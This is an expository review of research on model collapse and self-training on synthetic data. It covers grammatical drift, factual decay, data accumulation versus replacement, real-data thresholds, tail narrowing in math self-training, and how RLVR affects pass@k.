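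The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, was one sixtieth of the peak rate for the OLMo-2 7B model. The model generated its data only once, so the result doesn't show what happens over several generations. Some gains were temporary. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, training on the most random texts produced an early improvement that faded as training continued.

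LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, didn't improve at mathematics with the same procedure and became substantially worse at programming. Alemohammad and colleagues suggest that self-training brings out abilities that a model already has but rarely shows. They also found that perplexity was a poor guide to useful data. Texts by Qwen and LLaMA were almost equally unpredictable to the Qwen model on average, but only Qwen's own texts improved its reasoning. This is consistent with the failure of perplexity filtering for OLMo-2.

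A model can also keep stable test scores while losing much of another ability. In further experiments with Pythia research models, benchmark performance stayed level or improved while the models' ability to reproduce memorised passages word for word fell by over 95%. This loss may be welcome if the passages are private, but it would be a problem for a user who needs an exact quotation.

### Changes in grammar

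Average scores also show little about how the text changes. *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023) focused on linguistic diversity instead of performance. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, tracked 17 features of grammar and style in five small models with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each model generated 3,000 texts of 256 tokens, trained on them and repeated this ten times, with no human text added.

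Liu gave each feature a structural depth from 0 to 3, according to how many nested grammatical relations it requires. Connectives such as "however" have a depth of 0 because a writer can insert them almost anywhere. Passives and questions have a depth of 2, and the subjunctive ("if I were") has a depth of 3. Liu hypothesized that deeper structures disappear faster. The table shows how the frequency of some features changed in two of the models.

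| Feature | Depth | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectives ("however") | 0 | +126% | +109% |
| Hedges ("perhaps") | 0 | +44% | +293% |
| Question marks | 2 | −92% | +44% |
| Parentheses | 2 | −57% | +723% |
| Passive voice | 2 | −56% | −50% |
| Relative clauses | 2 | −28% | −11% |
| Adverbial clauses | 2 | +2% | +59% |
| Subjunctive | 3 | −53% | −44% |

In both models, connectives and hedges became more common, while passives and subjunctives became rarer. Questions and parentheses each rose in one model and fell in the other. Liu attributes the sharp increase in parentheses in Pythia-1.4B to a drift towards internet-forum style. Depth also does not predict the largest decline in GPT-2, a 99% fall in exclamation marks, which have a depth of 0.

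Across all five models, the rank correlation between depth and decline was 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation between a feature's original frequency and its decline was only 0.23. The evidence from single models is weaker. For GPT-2 alone, the correlation between depth and decline was 0.37, which was not statistically significant. In three shorter repeats, it was between 0.09 and 0.18.

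As a control, Liu trained GPT-2 on fresh human text for the same number of rounds and found practically no correlation with depth. Features still changed, and the fastest-growing one would increase by about 58% over ten rounds if its growth rate held. The control supports a link between self-training and the pattern of decline, but it doesn't show that every change in the table comes from self-training.

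Liu presents depth as a better explanation than rarity, but most of these features are far too common for sampling to eliminate. At GPT-2's original rate, 3,000 texts contain over 4,000 passives, and chance alone would change that number by only a few per cent over ten rounds. The number halved, so something else must have caused the drop, such as the way the models generated text or learned from it. The result therefore doesn't contradict the theory that sampling removes rare words first.

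The generation method affected the results. The main experiment used a temperature of 0.9, excluded improbable words and penalised repetition. When Liu instead sampled from the model's full distribution for five generations, the features at depth 2 declined by about 27% on average, and those at depth 0, which had increased in the main experiment, declined by about 11%. The spread of connectives and hedges may therefore depend more on the sampling settings than on self-training.

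Several common measures of complexity improved while questions and passives were disappearing from GPT-2's text. Words became longer, and the share of different words in each 100-word passage rose from 89% to 98%. The repetition penalty may have contributed. Liu argues that the text looked richer while its clause structure became poorer, but the evidence for poorer clause structure is mixed. The number of subordinate clauses per sentence rose by a third, and one of Liu's examples of impoverished text, supposedly without embedded questions, contains one in "hesitant about how quickly humans can adapt".

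GPT-2's perplexity on its own text fell from 41 to 13 over the same period. This means only that its text had become easier for it to predict, but a developer who monitored no other figure could mistake the drop for an improvement.

### Fluent answers with wrong facts

Grammatical text can also be false. In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 1B, a small instruction-following model from Google, on Wikipedia text of which 25%, 50% or 100% was synthetic. They tested it on 100 questions each about geography, history, religion and general facts.

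They describe three stages. The model first answers correctly, then gives wrong answers in the right format and with high confidence, and finally becomes incoherent. The later stages began sooner when a larger share of the training text was synthetic.

One question was why the Spanish came to America, with a passage about Hernando Cortés as evidence. Originally, the model gave the correct answer, expanding Spanish territory, with a probability of 0.999. When 25% of the training text was synthetic, the answer had changed by the sixth generation to "escaping oppression at home", with a probability of 0.94. At 50%, the same change had occurred by the fourth generation. At 100%, the fourth generation produced a fragment about a "brutal and brutal spectacle", and later answers became repetitive gibberish.

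The prompt format also affected how soon accuracy collapsed. On US history questions, with 50% synthetic text, accuracy collapsed by the sixth generation when the prompt included worked examples, but only by the eighth when it asked for a short answer. So a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model has lost the fact, because it may have lost the ability to handle that type of prompt.

Some automatic measures did not show the decline. With fully synthetic training, the model's perplexity on generated text was stable between generations 5 and 10, while the model became worse at predicting real text. A program that compared the model's answers with the correct answers even gave higher scores late in the experiment, apparently because long stretches of gibberish happened to share words with the correct answers.

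Keisha and colleagues also tested a remedy by running the same kind of loop with selected Wikipedia passages related to world religions. Accuracy on religion questions then fell by 0.05 percentage points per generation instead of 0.84. Over 15 generations, that adds up to a loss of less than 1 percentage point instead of about 13. The test covered only one subject, so it doesn't show whether knowledge of other subjects survived.

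The experiment can't establish that synthetic text caused the factual errors, because it had no comparison with a model trained only on real Wikipedia text. Training an instruction-following model on encyclopaedia articles might damage its ability to answer questions even if every article is genuine. The model declined faster when the synthetic share was higher, which suggests that synthetic text made things worse. But the paper is inconsistent about that share, using α for the synthetic portion in the main text and for the real portion in an appendix. The Cortés example is also inconsistent, because all three versions should start from the same unmodified model, but the one for fully synthetic training already gives the wrong answer at generation 0.

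## Replacing, mixing and accumulating real data

In most of the loops described so far, each model learned mainly from text the previous model had just written. A developer can also keep older data or collect new human data every round, and these choices strongly affect how much errors build up.

### Four rules for the training set

Under *replacement*, each model trains only on the previous model's output. Under *accumulation*, it trains on the original real data plus all earlier models' output. With a *fixed budget*, the pool grows in the same way, but each model trains on a random sample of constant size. With *fresh data*, every training set includes a share of newly collected real examples. The table assumes a million real examples at the start and up to a million synthetic ones per round.

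| Rule | Training set of generation 10 | Real examples in it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 1 million, all from the previous model | none |
| Accumulation | 10 million | 1 million (10%) |
| Fixed budget | 1 million, drawn from those 10 million | about 100,000 (10%) |
| Fresh data, 10% share | 1 million | 100,000 (10%), new each round |

By generation 100, the real share is 1% under accumulation and with a fixed budget, but still 10% with fresh data.

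The rules also differ in how well they preserve rare cases. Suppose one original example mentions a ferret. Under replacement, once a model writes nothing about ferrets, its successors can't learn about them. Under accumulation, the original example stays in every training set. With a fixed budget, the example has a one in ten chance of being in generation 10's sample, and a later sample can still include it. If the original data never mentioned ferrets, only fresh data can reliably add them.

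### Error growth in linear regression

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference between replacement and accumulation with linear regression, where the mathematics is exact. Each example has d input numbers and a label, which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise with variance σ². The first model estimates the weights from T real examples. It then labels the same T inputs with its estimated weights and adds new noise, and the next model learns from those labels. The test error is the expected squared difference between a model's predictions and the correct noise-free values. For a single fit to real data, it is

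V = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

Under replacement, each model starts from its predecessor's weights and adds an independent error. The expected squares of these errors add up, so the test error after n generations is n × V.

Under accumulation, model n learns from n equally large blocks of labels. The first n − 1 blocks are the previous model's training set, so by themselves they would reproduce the previous model's weights. The previous model also generated the newest block, so that block would give the same weights plus one new error. Because all blocks share the same inputs, the fit to the whole set is the average over the blocks:

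new weights = previous weights + (new error) / n

The new error therefore adds only V/n² to the test error. The total is V × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds V × π²/6, or about 1.64 V.

More data alone doesn't explain this. If the training set grows just as fast but comes entirely from the latest model, round n adds V/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, though only logarithmically.

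For a numerical example, take 10 inputs, 111 examples per round and a noise variance of 1, so that V = 10/100 = 0.1.

| Rule | Generation 1 | Generation 10 | Generation 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10.00 | none |
| Replacement with growing sets | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.52 | none |
| Fresh data, 10% share | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Fixed budget | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
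| Accumulation | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The rows for fresh data and the fixed budget follow from the same reasoning but are approximate, because the inputs vary from sample to sample. With 10% fresh data, each round shrinks the inherited error by a tenth and adds a new error of V, so the limit is V/(1 − 0.9²). With a fixed budget, the random selection adds further error each round, and the limit is V × (π²/2 − 2).

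Accumulation does best here even though its share of real data falls towards zero, but it still does worse than ignoring the synthetic data. Training on only the original 111 examples would keep the error at 0.10. Training on 1,110 real examples, as many as accumulation uses in total by generation 10, would reduce it to 0.009. The bound of π²/6 limits the harm from synthetic data in this model but does not imply any benefit.

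### Language models trained on stories

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each generation produced as much text as the original collection. The table shows the loss (the natural logarithm of perplexity) on test stories, so lower is better.

| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulation | Generation 4, replacement | Generation 10, replacement |
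|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| Same, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Same, one fifth of the data | 2.56 | 2.28 | 3.21 | 3.72 |
| One fifth of the data, three epochs | 1.99 | 1.87 | 2.62 | not reported |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not reported |

Perplexity rose from 6 to 18 over ten generations when data was replaced at the normal temperature, and reached about 19,000 at a temperature of 0.3. Making the replacement sets grow as fast as the accumulated ones slowed the decline in performance but didn't stop it. With these larger sets, the 9-million-parameter model had a loss of 2.18 in generation 4.

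Much of the apparent improvement from accumulation probably comes from longer training. Most models trained on their data only once, so a larger dataset also meant more training steps. With one fifth of the stories, accumulating four datasets reduced the loss from 2.56 to 2.28. Training three times on the real stories alone reduced it to 1.99.

The original stories were also synthetic, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had generated them. The experiment can still show whether later models drift from the first dataset. But stories at a kindergarten reading level have far fewer rare words and facts than the web, so they are a weak test of tail loss.

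Kazdan and colleagues extended the comparison to an existing model by fine-tuning Google's Gemma 2 on HelpSteer 2, a dataset from Nvidia. Replacement again raised the test loss from one generation to the next, while accumulation kept it stable. They found the same contrast when they applied kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on every data point, to four standard artificial datasets. With a fixed budget, the loss grew faster than under accumulation but more slowly than under replacement, as in the regression example.

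### Molecules and faces

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a different pattern of decline in a diffusion model that generates molecule shapes. Under replacement, the model got much worse in the first round of synthetic training but barely worsened after that. Under accumulation, its loss stayed roughly constant over eight rounds.

Faces were a harder case. The team trained variational autoencoders, which compress images into a short code and reconstruct them from it, on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Under replacement, the models eventually produced a single face. Under accumulation, the test error still rose, though much more slowly. The generated faces continued to vary in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared. The models could still reconstruct glasses and hats from photographs that contained them, so they had stopped generating these details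 without losing the ability to represent them. Checking only whether average error exploded would miss this loss of the tails.

The 2023 study of image generators by Alemohammad and colleagues compared three loops. One used only synthetic images, one added synthetic images to a fixed set of real ones, and one brought in fresh real images each round. According to *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024), only the loop with fresh data avoided degradation. The disagreement over the StyleGAN2 face generator, whose error doubled and then levelled off, concerns the loop with a fixed real set. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) says that a loop *mitigates* the problem if quality levels off below that of the first generation, and *prevents* it only if quality doesn't fall at all. By this standard, accumulation mitigated the damage to the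 CelebA faces.

### When accumulation fails

The regression proof assumes that each model's new errors are random and cancel out on average. If every model instead added the same error b in the same direction, accumulating data would dilute that error to b/n in round n, and the total drift would be b × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n). The sum grows without limit, but it reaches only 2.9b after ten rounds and 5.2b after a hundred.

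A low sampling temperature causes this kind of one-sided error. In the earlier pet example, ten rounds of replacement at a temperature of 0.9 reduced the ferret's share from 1% to about one in 200,000. If every round instead adds an equally large synthetic dataset to the pool, the share falls much more slowly, but it still drops to about 0.45% after ten rounds and continues to decline.

Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, cite a more general result about such a growing pool. Without fresh human data, the learned distribution will, with high probability, eventually come close to either putting all the probability on a single outcome or making all outcomes equally likely. The results from the language models trained at a temperature of 0.3 don't contradict this, because they cover only four generations and average loss is a poor measure of what happens to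 rare words.

Accumulation may also fail if synthetic data are added too fast. Gerstgrasser and colleagues discuss an experiment by Martínez and colleagues in which image quality declined quickly even though old data stayed in the pool. The decline seemed to happen only when each round added twice as many synthetic images as the pool already contained. The dataset was also much smaller and the model had a different design, so the cause is unclear.

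### Strong model collapse

The result that seems to conflict most directly with accumulation also comes from linear regression. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, showed that even a small, constant share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. In their simplest case, with n examples in total, the test error is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c²

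Here p is the share of data that is synthetic, and c² measures how far the synthetic labels are from the correct ones, apart from random noise. Adding data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error cannot fall below p²c².

The abstract warns that a synthetic share of just 1% can cause collapse. This is correct under the definition based on scaling laws, but the error floor may be very low. With 10 inputs, σ² = 1 and c² = 1, a 1% share gives a floor of 0.0001, and ordinary sampling error falls to that level only at 100,000 examples. A 10% share gives a floor of 0.01, which sampling error reaches at about 1,000 examples. The introduction also says that even small quantities of synthetic data can make a model produce "gibberish", but the formula does not imply this.

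Giving synthetic examples less weight removes the floor in this model only if their weight falls to zero. As the dataset grows, the best weight approaches zero, which means discarding the synthetic examples.

Both regression results can be true. Gerstgrasser and colleagues show that error doesn't grow without limit over many rounds when data accumulate, and Dohmatob and colleagues show that error doesn't fall towards zero as the dataset grows if a constant share of the data is flawed. The numerical example is consistent with both, since error under accumulation stays below 0.165 but never falls below 0.10.

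The amount of real data also determines whether synthetic examples help. Kazdan and colleagues found that a small amount of synthetic data could reduce test loss when real data were scarce, but that any amount increased it when real data were plentiful. The fuller version of the *Strong Model Collapse* formula gives the same pattern if the generator was trained on other data. With 10 inputs, σ² = 1 and synthetic labels with c² = 0.1, adding 50 synthetic examples to 50 real ones lowers the error from 0.25 to 0.14, because the reduction in sampling error outweighs the harm from the flawed labels. Adding 5,000 synthetic examples to 5,000 real ones raises the error from 0.002 to 0.026.

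Dohmatob and colleagues tested their theory on handwritten digits and on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. For digits, improvement slowed and eventually stopped as the synthetic share rose. For GPT-2, synthetic text slowed improvement, and the team expected a plateau to follow but did not observe one. The text used as real data in the GPT-2 test was itself machine-written, consisting of children's stories generated by the Mixtral model.

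Making models larger didn't reliably protect them from collapse. Among GPT-2 models trained only on synthetic stories, deeper ones did better below 10 billion training tokens, but shallower ones did better above 30 billion.

Two studies of pretraining, the long first phase of training a language model, suggest that the type of synthetic text matters as well as its share. *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (2024) found that performance fell as the synthetic proportion rose. It proposes editing individual tokens in human text instead of generating whole texts. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), rephrased web text produced most of the benefits, while newly generated textbook-style text often made models worse, even when mixed with a lot of natural text. Both methods that helped start from human writing, which may preserve rare content that a model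 would seldom produce on its own. These studies cover only one round of training on synthetic text, so they can't show how errors compound over repeated rounds.

### How much real data is enough

No single minimum share of real data applies to all models. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) proves, for a simple statistical language model, that training only on synthetic data always ends in collapse. It also proves that a model trained on a mixture stays close to the original only if the amount of synthetic data is carefully limited. Work from 2026 gives more specific answers for particular kinds of model.

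Khelifa and colleagues studied diffusion models that receive a share α of fresh real data each round. They found that, as long as the errors in each round are small, the effect of an error made m rounds ago is multiplied by (1 − α)^(2m). With 10% fresh data, an error from ten rounds ago still has 12% of its original effect. With 50%, it has about a millionth. Each round also adds a new error, so fresh data can keep the total error bounded but not eliminate it. In a simulation with several clusters of points, the clusters kept dispersing over 20 generations with 10% fresh data, spread moderately with 50% and remained stable with 90%.

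Even perfect learning may not be enough to preserve the real distribution. Developers usually stop a diffusion model slightly before it has removed all the noise, because the last steps are numerically unstable. The next model then learns the remaining noise as part of the image. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, proved that this alone makes the loop settle on a blurred version of the real distribution. The limit is a mixture of data blurred different numbers of times. The average is 1/α, where α is the fraction of fresh data, so it is ten rounds with 10% fresh data and two with 50%.

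Fine structure, such as the separation between neighbouring clusters, fades before broad features like the mean. More fresh data reduce the blur, but one round of it remains even when nearly 100% of the training data are fresh. If the sampler stops closer to the end with each generation, and the remaining gap shrinks to zero, the blur eventually stops compounding.

Marchi and colleagues studied models that choose from a fixed list of outcomes, such as words. Each round adds human and synthetic examples to a growing pool, and the researchers calculated a ratio of human to synthetic data that guarantees stability. They measured error with the Fisher-Rao distance, which stays large between distributions with no outcomes in common, however long the list is. The Euclidean distance between such distributions can be close to zero when probability is spread over many outcomes.

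In the simplest case, with a temperature of 1 and no training error, the guarantee requires more than 2/δ² human examples for every synthetic one, where δ is the probability of the rarest outcome. In the pet example, where the ferret has a probability of 1%, that is more than 20,000.

The proof shows only that ratios above this threshold are enough to prevent collapse, although the paper describes the threshold as the minimum required. In the same simplest case, the paper's own equation shows that any constant positive ratio, however small, pulls the model back to the human distribution.

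A result in *Physical Review Letters* shows that even a single real data point can be enough to prevent collapse for exponential families, a class of simple distributions that includes bell curves. Suppose, for example, that the model is a bell curve with a known variance, and every training set contains the same real point and n − 1 points from the latest model. Each round, the real point pulls the fitted mean back towards itself by a fraction 1/n. This pull is weak, but it stops the mean from drifting away indefinitely.

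The error stays bounded but is not small. The mean ends up with an expected squared distance of about σ²/2 from the real point, which is itself typically one standard deviation from the true mean, so the total expected squared error is about 1.5σ². With 100 points per generation, that is 150 times the first model's error, and pure replacement would take about 150 generations to reach it. Using a new real point each round would reduce the limit to about 0.5σ².

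A single point can therefore be enough to keep the error finite, but guaranteeing that a model stays close to a long list of rare outcomes may require thousands of human examples for each synthetic one.

### Is full replacement realistic?

Schaeffer and colleagues object that full replacement doesn't resemble how developers build training sets. Kazdan and colleagues make the same argument about the web, where new pages appear but old ones aren't deleted en masse. Training sets have also grown. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1, 2 trillion for Llama 2 and 15 trillion for Llama 3.

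Transformer's *Synthetic data is more useful than you think* attributes the gap between academic warnings and industry experience to the design of the *Nature* experiment, which discarded the human data and didn't verify the synthetic text. The article leaves out the version of the experiment that kept 10% of the original data, but the decline in that version was minor, which supports the case for retaining real data.

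Unlimited accumulation isn't fully realistic either. Computing power may not keep up with the growth of available text, so developers may have to train on a sample. For this reason, Kazdan and colleagues studied a fixed training budget, under which models slowly get worse. Old text also can't supply facts about later events. If models write most of the text about a new subject, there may be little human writing on it to train on, even though the web as a whole contains a great deal.

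Gerstgrasser and colleagues call accumulation "maximally pessimistic" because it assumes that nobody filters the synthetic data or adds new human data. But it also makes the optimistic assumptions that the original data remain available and that each round adds only a constant amount. Replacement is more realistic when a developer repeatedly updates a model on its own newly generated solutions or labels.

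Knowing the share of machine-written text on the web wouldn't show which rule fits best. A developer may remove duplicates, exclude suspicious sites and give trusted sources more weight, so the share in a training set can be very different from the share online. Estimates of the online share also depend on whether they count all pages or only new ones, and on how reliably a detector recognises machine-written text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues could only presume that the Llama models' growing datasets included machine-written material.

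None of the experiments described here shows collapse in a deployed commercial model. According to Transformer, people at AI companies say synthetic data are already producing results. Such reports are evidence against a general collapse in performance, but the companies have a stake in the method's success. A model can also improve on average while losing rare cases. To detect such a loss, researchers would need to test successive models on the same rare cases and know how the training data had changed.

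## Self-training on mathematics problems

In self-training, a model repeatedly learns from worked solutions it has just written, so each round's data usually replace the previous round's. Mathematics suits this method because exercises come with an answer key, and a program can discard every solution that ends in a wrong answer. This filtering removes many errors, but it doesn't prevent the loss of rare cases, which here are the problems the model seldom solves.

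### Sampling, checking and fine-tuning

One round of the method has four steps:

1. The model writes k solutions to each training problem, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. A program compares the final answers with the key and keeps the solutions that match.
3. A developer fine-tunes a model on these solutions.
4. The fine-tuned model attempts the same problems in the next round.

The approach goes back to *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner, 2022). *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) points out that it needs questions and final answers but no human-written solutions. When the model failed a problem, it was given the correct answer and wrote a justification, which was also added to the training data. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the gains were comparable to those from fine-tuning a model 30 times larger. But the first round works only if the model already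 does better than chance, and GPT-2 couldn't get started even on arithmetic. Yes-or-no questions also caused trouble because a lucky guess passes the check even when the reasoning is bad.

Among STaR's successors, V-STaR also keeps the model's wrong solutions and uses them to train a verifier. Quiet-STaR has the model write short internal rationales while it predicts ordinary text.

### How a perfect key narrows the data

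Suppose half the training problems are easy, with a 90% chance of success per attempt, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. With k = 8 attempts per problem, an easy problem yields 7.2 accepted solutions on average and a hard one 0.4. Only about 5% of the solutions in the resulting training set are therefore to hard problems, even though the answer key has no errors.

More attempts don't change this share. With k = 64, the averages are 57.6 and 3.2 correct solutions, in the same ratio as before. Keeping only one correct solution per problem raises the share. With eight attempts, an easy problem almost always contributes a solution and a hard problem does so with probability 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%, so hard problems make up about 25% of the data. Combining this rule with 64 attempts raises their share to 49%. But if the model solves a problem only once in 1,000 attempts, 64 attempts produce a correct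 solution only 6% of the time.

An unsolved problem stays in the training set, where a later model may solve it, so it can return, unlike a word that disappears from a word list. The narrowing therefore doesn't have to get worse. If practice on easy problems raises the success rates to 95% on easy problems and 10% on hard ones, the hard problems' share of the next dataset grows from 5% to almost 10%. If the success rate on hard problems is only 3%, their share shrinks to 3%. For any single problem, however, an unusual but correct method can disappear from the accepted solutions, as the ferret did from the pet sentences.

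### Tail narrowing in four models

Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, tested Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-Math-7B. They first varied the number of attempts per problem on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With one or two attempts, both Llama models and Mistral performed worse after self-training than after ordinary fine-tuning on the original solutions. With more attempts, performance improved but stopped rising after the third iteration.

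The paper reports that the largest gains came in the first iteration, which in its numbering is ordinary fine-tuning on the original solutions. Self-training therefore contributed less than the curves may suggest.

The team then compared the self-generated solutions with the original ones. On MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty, the self-generated data contained a smaller share of hard problems. The self-generated solutions were also generally shorter, most often around 200 tokens long, and had lower perplexity when Llama3-8B scored them.

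The shift in difficulty is the most direct evidence of tail narrowing. The differences in length and predictability could partly reflect style, because a model may write shorter and more predictable solutions than a person even to the same problem. All three comparisons are between self-generated data and the originals, so they show less about whether the narrowing grows from round to round.

To test whether the missing problems mattered, the team added the reference solution for every problem that the model had failed in all k attempts. This improved all four models, reducing the losses at k = 1 and k = 2 and raising the later plateau somewhat. But the added solutions came from outside the self-training loop, so the benefit could come from their quality as well as from the better balance of problems.

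### Four kinds of hint

Instead of adding reference solutions directly, Ding and colleagues used them to help the model write its own. They gave hints on problems that the model solved in fewer than half of its attempts:

- An *answer hint* gives the correct final answer.
- A *rationale hint* gives the full reference solution as a guide.
- In *interactive sampling*, a larger model, Llama3-70B-Instruct, explains the mistake in a failed attempt.
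- A *state reset* gives the first steps of the reference solution, adding more after further failures.

The training set had 10,000 problems from AQuA (multiple-choice algebra), GSM8K and MATH. The table shows average accuracy on the test problems from the same three datasets. Coverage is the share of training problems with at least one accepted solution.

| Method | Attempts, Llama3 | Coverage, Llama3 | Llama3-8B | Llama2-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Mistral-7B |
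|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original solutions only | none | – | 37.3 | 21.0 | 50.0 | 28.3 |
| Self-training, k = 8 | 240,000 | 68.6% | 36.9 | 21.5 | 52.2 | 25.2 |
| Up to 64 extra attempts at hard problems | 850,000 | 86.4% | 38.2 | 23.7 | 54.0 | 28.2 |
| Up to 128 extra attempts | 1,260,000 | 88.7% | 37.6 | 23.8 | 52.4 | 28.3 |
| Answer hint | 310,000 | 98.5% | 38.7 | 23.4 | 53.8 | 28.1 |
| Rationale hint | 290,000 | 99.8% | 39.1 | 24.3 | 53.7 | 29.1 |
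| Interactive sampling | 310,000 | 97.3% | 39.3 | 25.0 | 55.7 | 29.0 |
| State reset | 320,000 | 90.2% | 41.6 | 25.9 | 55.0 | 31.2 |

Plain self-training lowered average accuracy for Llama3 and Mistral. Llama3's entire loss came from MATH, the hardest of the three sets, where its accuracy fell from 15.0% to 11.7%, while its GSM8K accuracy rose from 57.5% to 59.1%. Tail narrowing would produce this pattern, but Llama2 and DeepSeek-Math improved on MATH. Ding and colleagues restarted from the original pretrained model in every round, so forgetting couldn't build up in the weights across rounds.

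Extra attempts let the models solve more training problems, but this didn't always make the next model better. Llama3 scored 9.7% on MATH with up to 128 extra attempts, lower than after plain self-training. DeepSeek-Math scored 33.1% on MATH with up to 64 extra attempts and 25.8% with up to 128.

State resets had the lowest coverage of the four hints for every model, yet they gave the best average for three of the four models. This is probably because the model still has to finish the solution itself. Models given a rationale hint often skipped steps. For example, one problem was to find how much of a $5,000 salary remains after rent, food and travel. The reference solution calculates each expense, but Llama2 wrote that the expenses were $3,000 without calculating them, then subtracted.

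Answer hints also weaken the filter. A correct final answer is evidence of sound reasoning only if the model had to find it, and a model that is given the answer can attach it to any argument. The paper gives examples of solutions with unsound reasoning that passed the filter. Smaller models may also struggle to reason backwards from an answer. In a separate test, answer hints improved on plain self-training by 3.3 points for a model with 13 billion parameters, but by 0.6 points for one with 1.3 billion.

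For Llama3, state resets needed about a quarter as many attempts as the largest brute-force run. That count doesn't reflect that interactive sampling requires a 70-billion-parameter model, or that every method except the answer hint uses worked reference solutions, which STaR was designed to do without. Differences of about a point between the hints may also be due to chance, because the AQuA test has only 254 questions and makes up a third of the average.

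### Higher accuracy with less variety

Since average accuracy can hide losses on hard problems, researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a problem with success probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In the example with success rates of 90% and 5%, pass@1 is 47.5% and pass@256 is nearly 100%. If training changes the rates to 99% and 0.1%, pass@1 rises to 49.6%, but pass@256 falls to 61%.

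Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, looked for such hidden losses in Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. They used GSM8K, MATH, a set of common-sense questions and a set of programming tasks, and sampled 50 solutions per problem. One version of the loop fine-tuned the model on correct solutions. Another used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of correct and wrong solutions to make the correct one more probable relative to the wrong one. A third alternated between the two methods.

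Accuracy generally rose for four or five iterations, then levelled off or slipped. For example, fine-tuning raised Llama2's accuracy on GSM8K from 41.6% to 53.9%. But the team examined Mistral more closely and found that its solutions became less varied under all three methods. Both correct and incorrect solutions had fewer distinct word sequences, differed less in meaning and, for mathematics, used fewer distinct equations.

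The team also collected the problems that later models solved but the first fine-tuned model got wrong when it gave its most probable answer. When they gave the first model up to 64 tries at each of these problems, it solved nearly all of them. Wu and colleagues conclude that self-training mainly helped the model select correct answers it could already produce. This evidence is weaker for the common-sense questions because they are multiple-choice, so 64 guesses will usually include the right option.

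The team also trained Mistral on GSM8K and then tested it on harder algebra problems from MATH. Fine-tuning and the alternating method lowered overall accuracy. DPO raised it, but the gap in accuracy between the easiest and hardest levels widened. The team says that DPO improved on simple problems "at the expense of solving more complex ones", but their measure alone can't establish this. They divided the gap by accuracy on the easiest level. If that accuracy rises from 40% to 50% while accuracy on the hardest level stays at 10%, the measure grows from 75% to 80% without any loss on hard problems.

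### Reinforcement learning with checked answers

Researchers also dispute the same question about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a common way of training models to reason. The model again samples several answers, and a program checks them. Training then makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable, rather than discarding the wrong ones.

GRPO, a widely used version, weights each answer by its reward minus the average reward for the same problem, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. One correct answer among eight gets a weight of about +2.6, and each wrong one gets −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the problem has no effect on training. For a problem with a 5% success rate, this happens 66% of the time.

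Even when a model finds a correct answer to a hard problem, training can reduce the variety of its solutions. Probabilities must add up to 1, so reinforcing one correct solution lowers the probability of others, including correct ones the model didn't sample. *AGPO* (2026) gives this as one reason pass@k can fall.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with up to 1,024 samples per problem. The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models overtook them as the number of samples grew. On the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 samples per problem.

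The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH and measured its progress. Each cell shows pass@1 followed by pass@256.

| Training steps | Training problems | New problems from the same set | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9, 67.2 | 10.2, 69.1 | 34.5, 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1, 66.3 | 25.1, 68.3 | 74.4, 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6, 65.3 | 27.1, 66.6 | 75.4, 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5, 64.3 | 28.3, 63.9 | 76.3, 95.4 |

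The losses at k = 256 are much smaller than the gains at k = 1, but on the new problems the losses grew with training. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on these problems rose by 3.2 points while pass@256 fell by 4.4.

Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model could solve. Of 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Of 51 programming problems, the trained model failed four that the base model had solved and solved one that the base model hadn't. They conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach but doesn't add new ones. The newly solved programming problem is a possible exception, though it could be luck.

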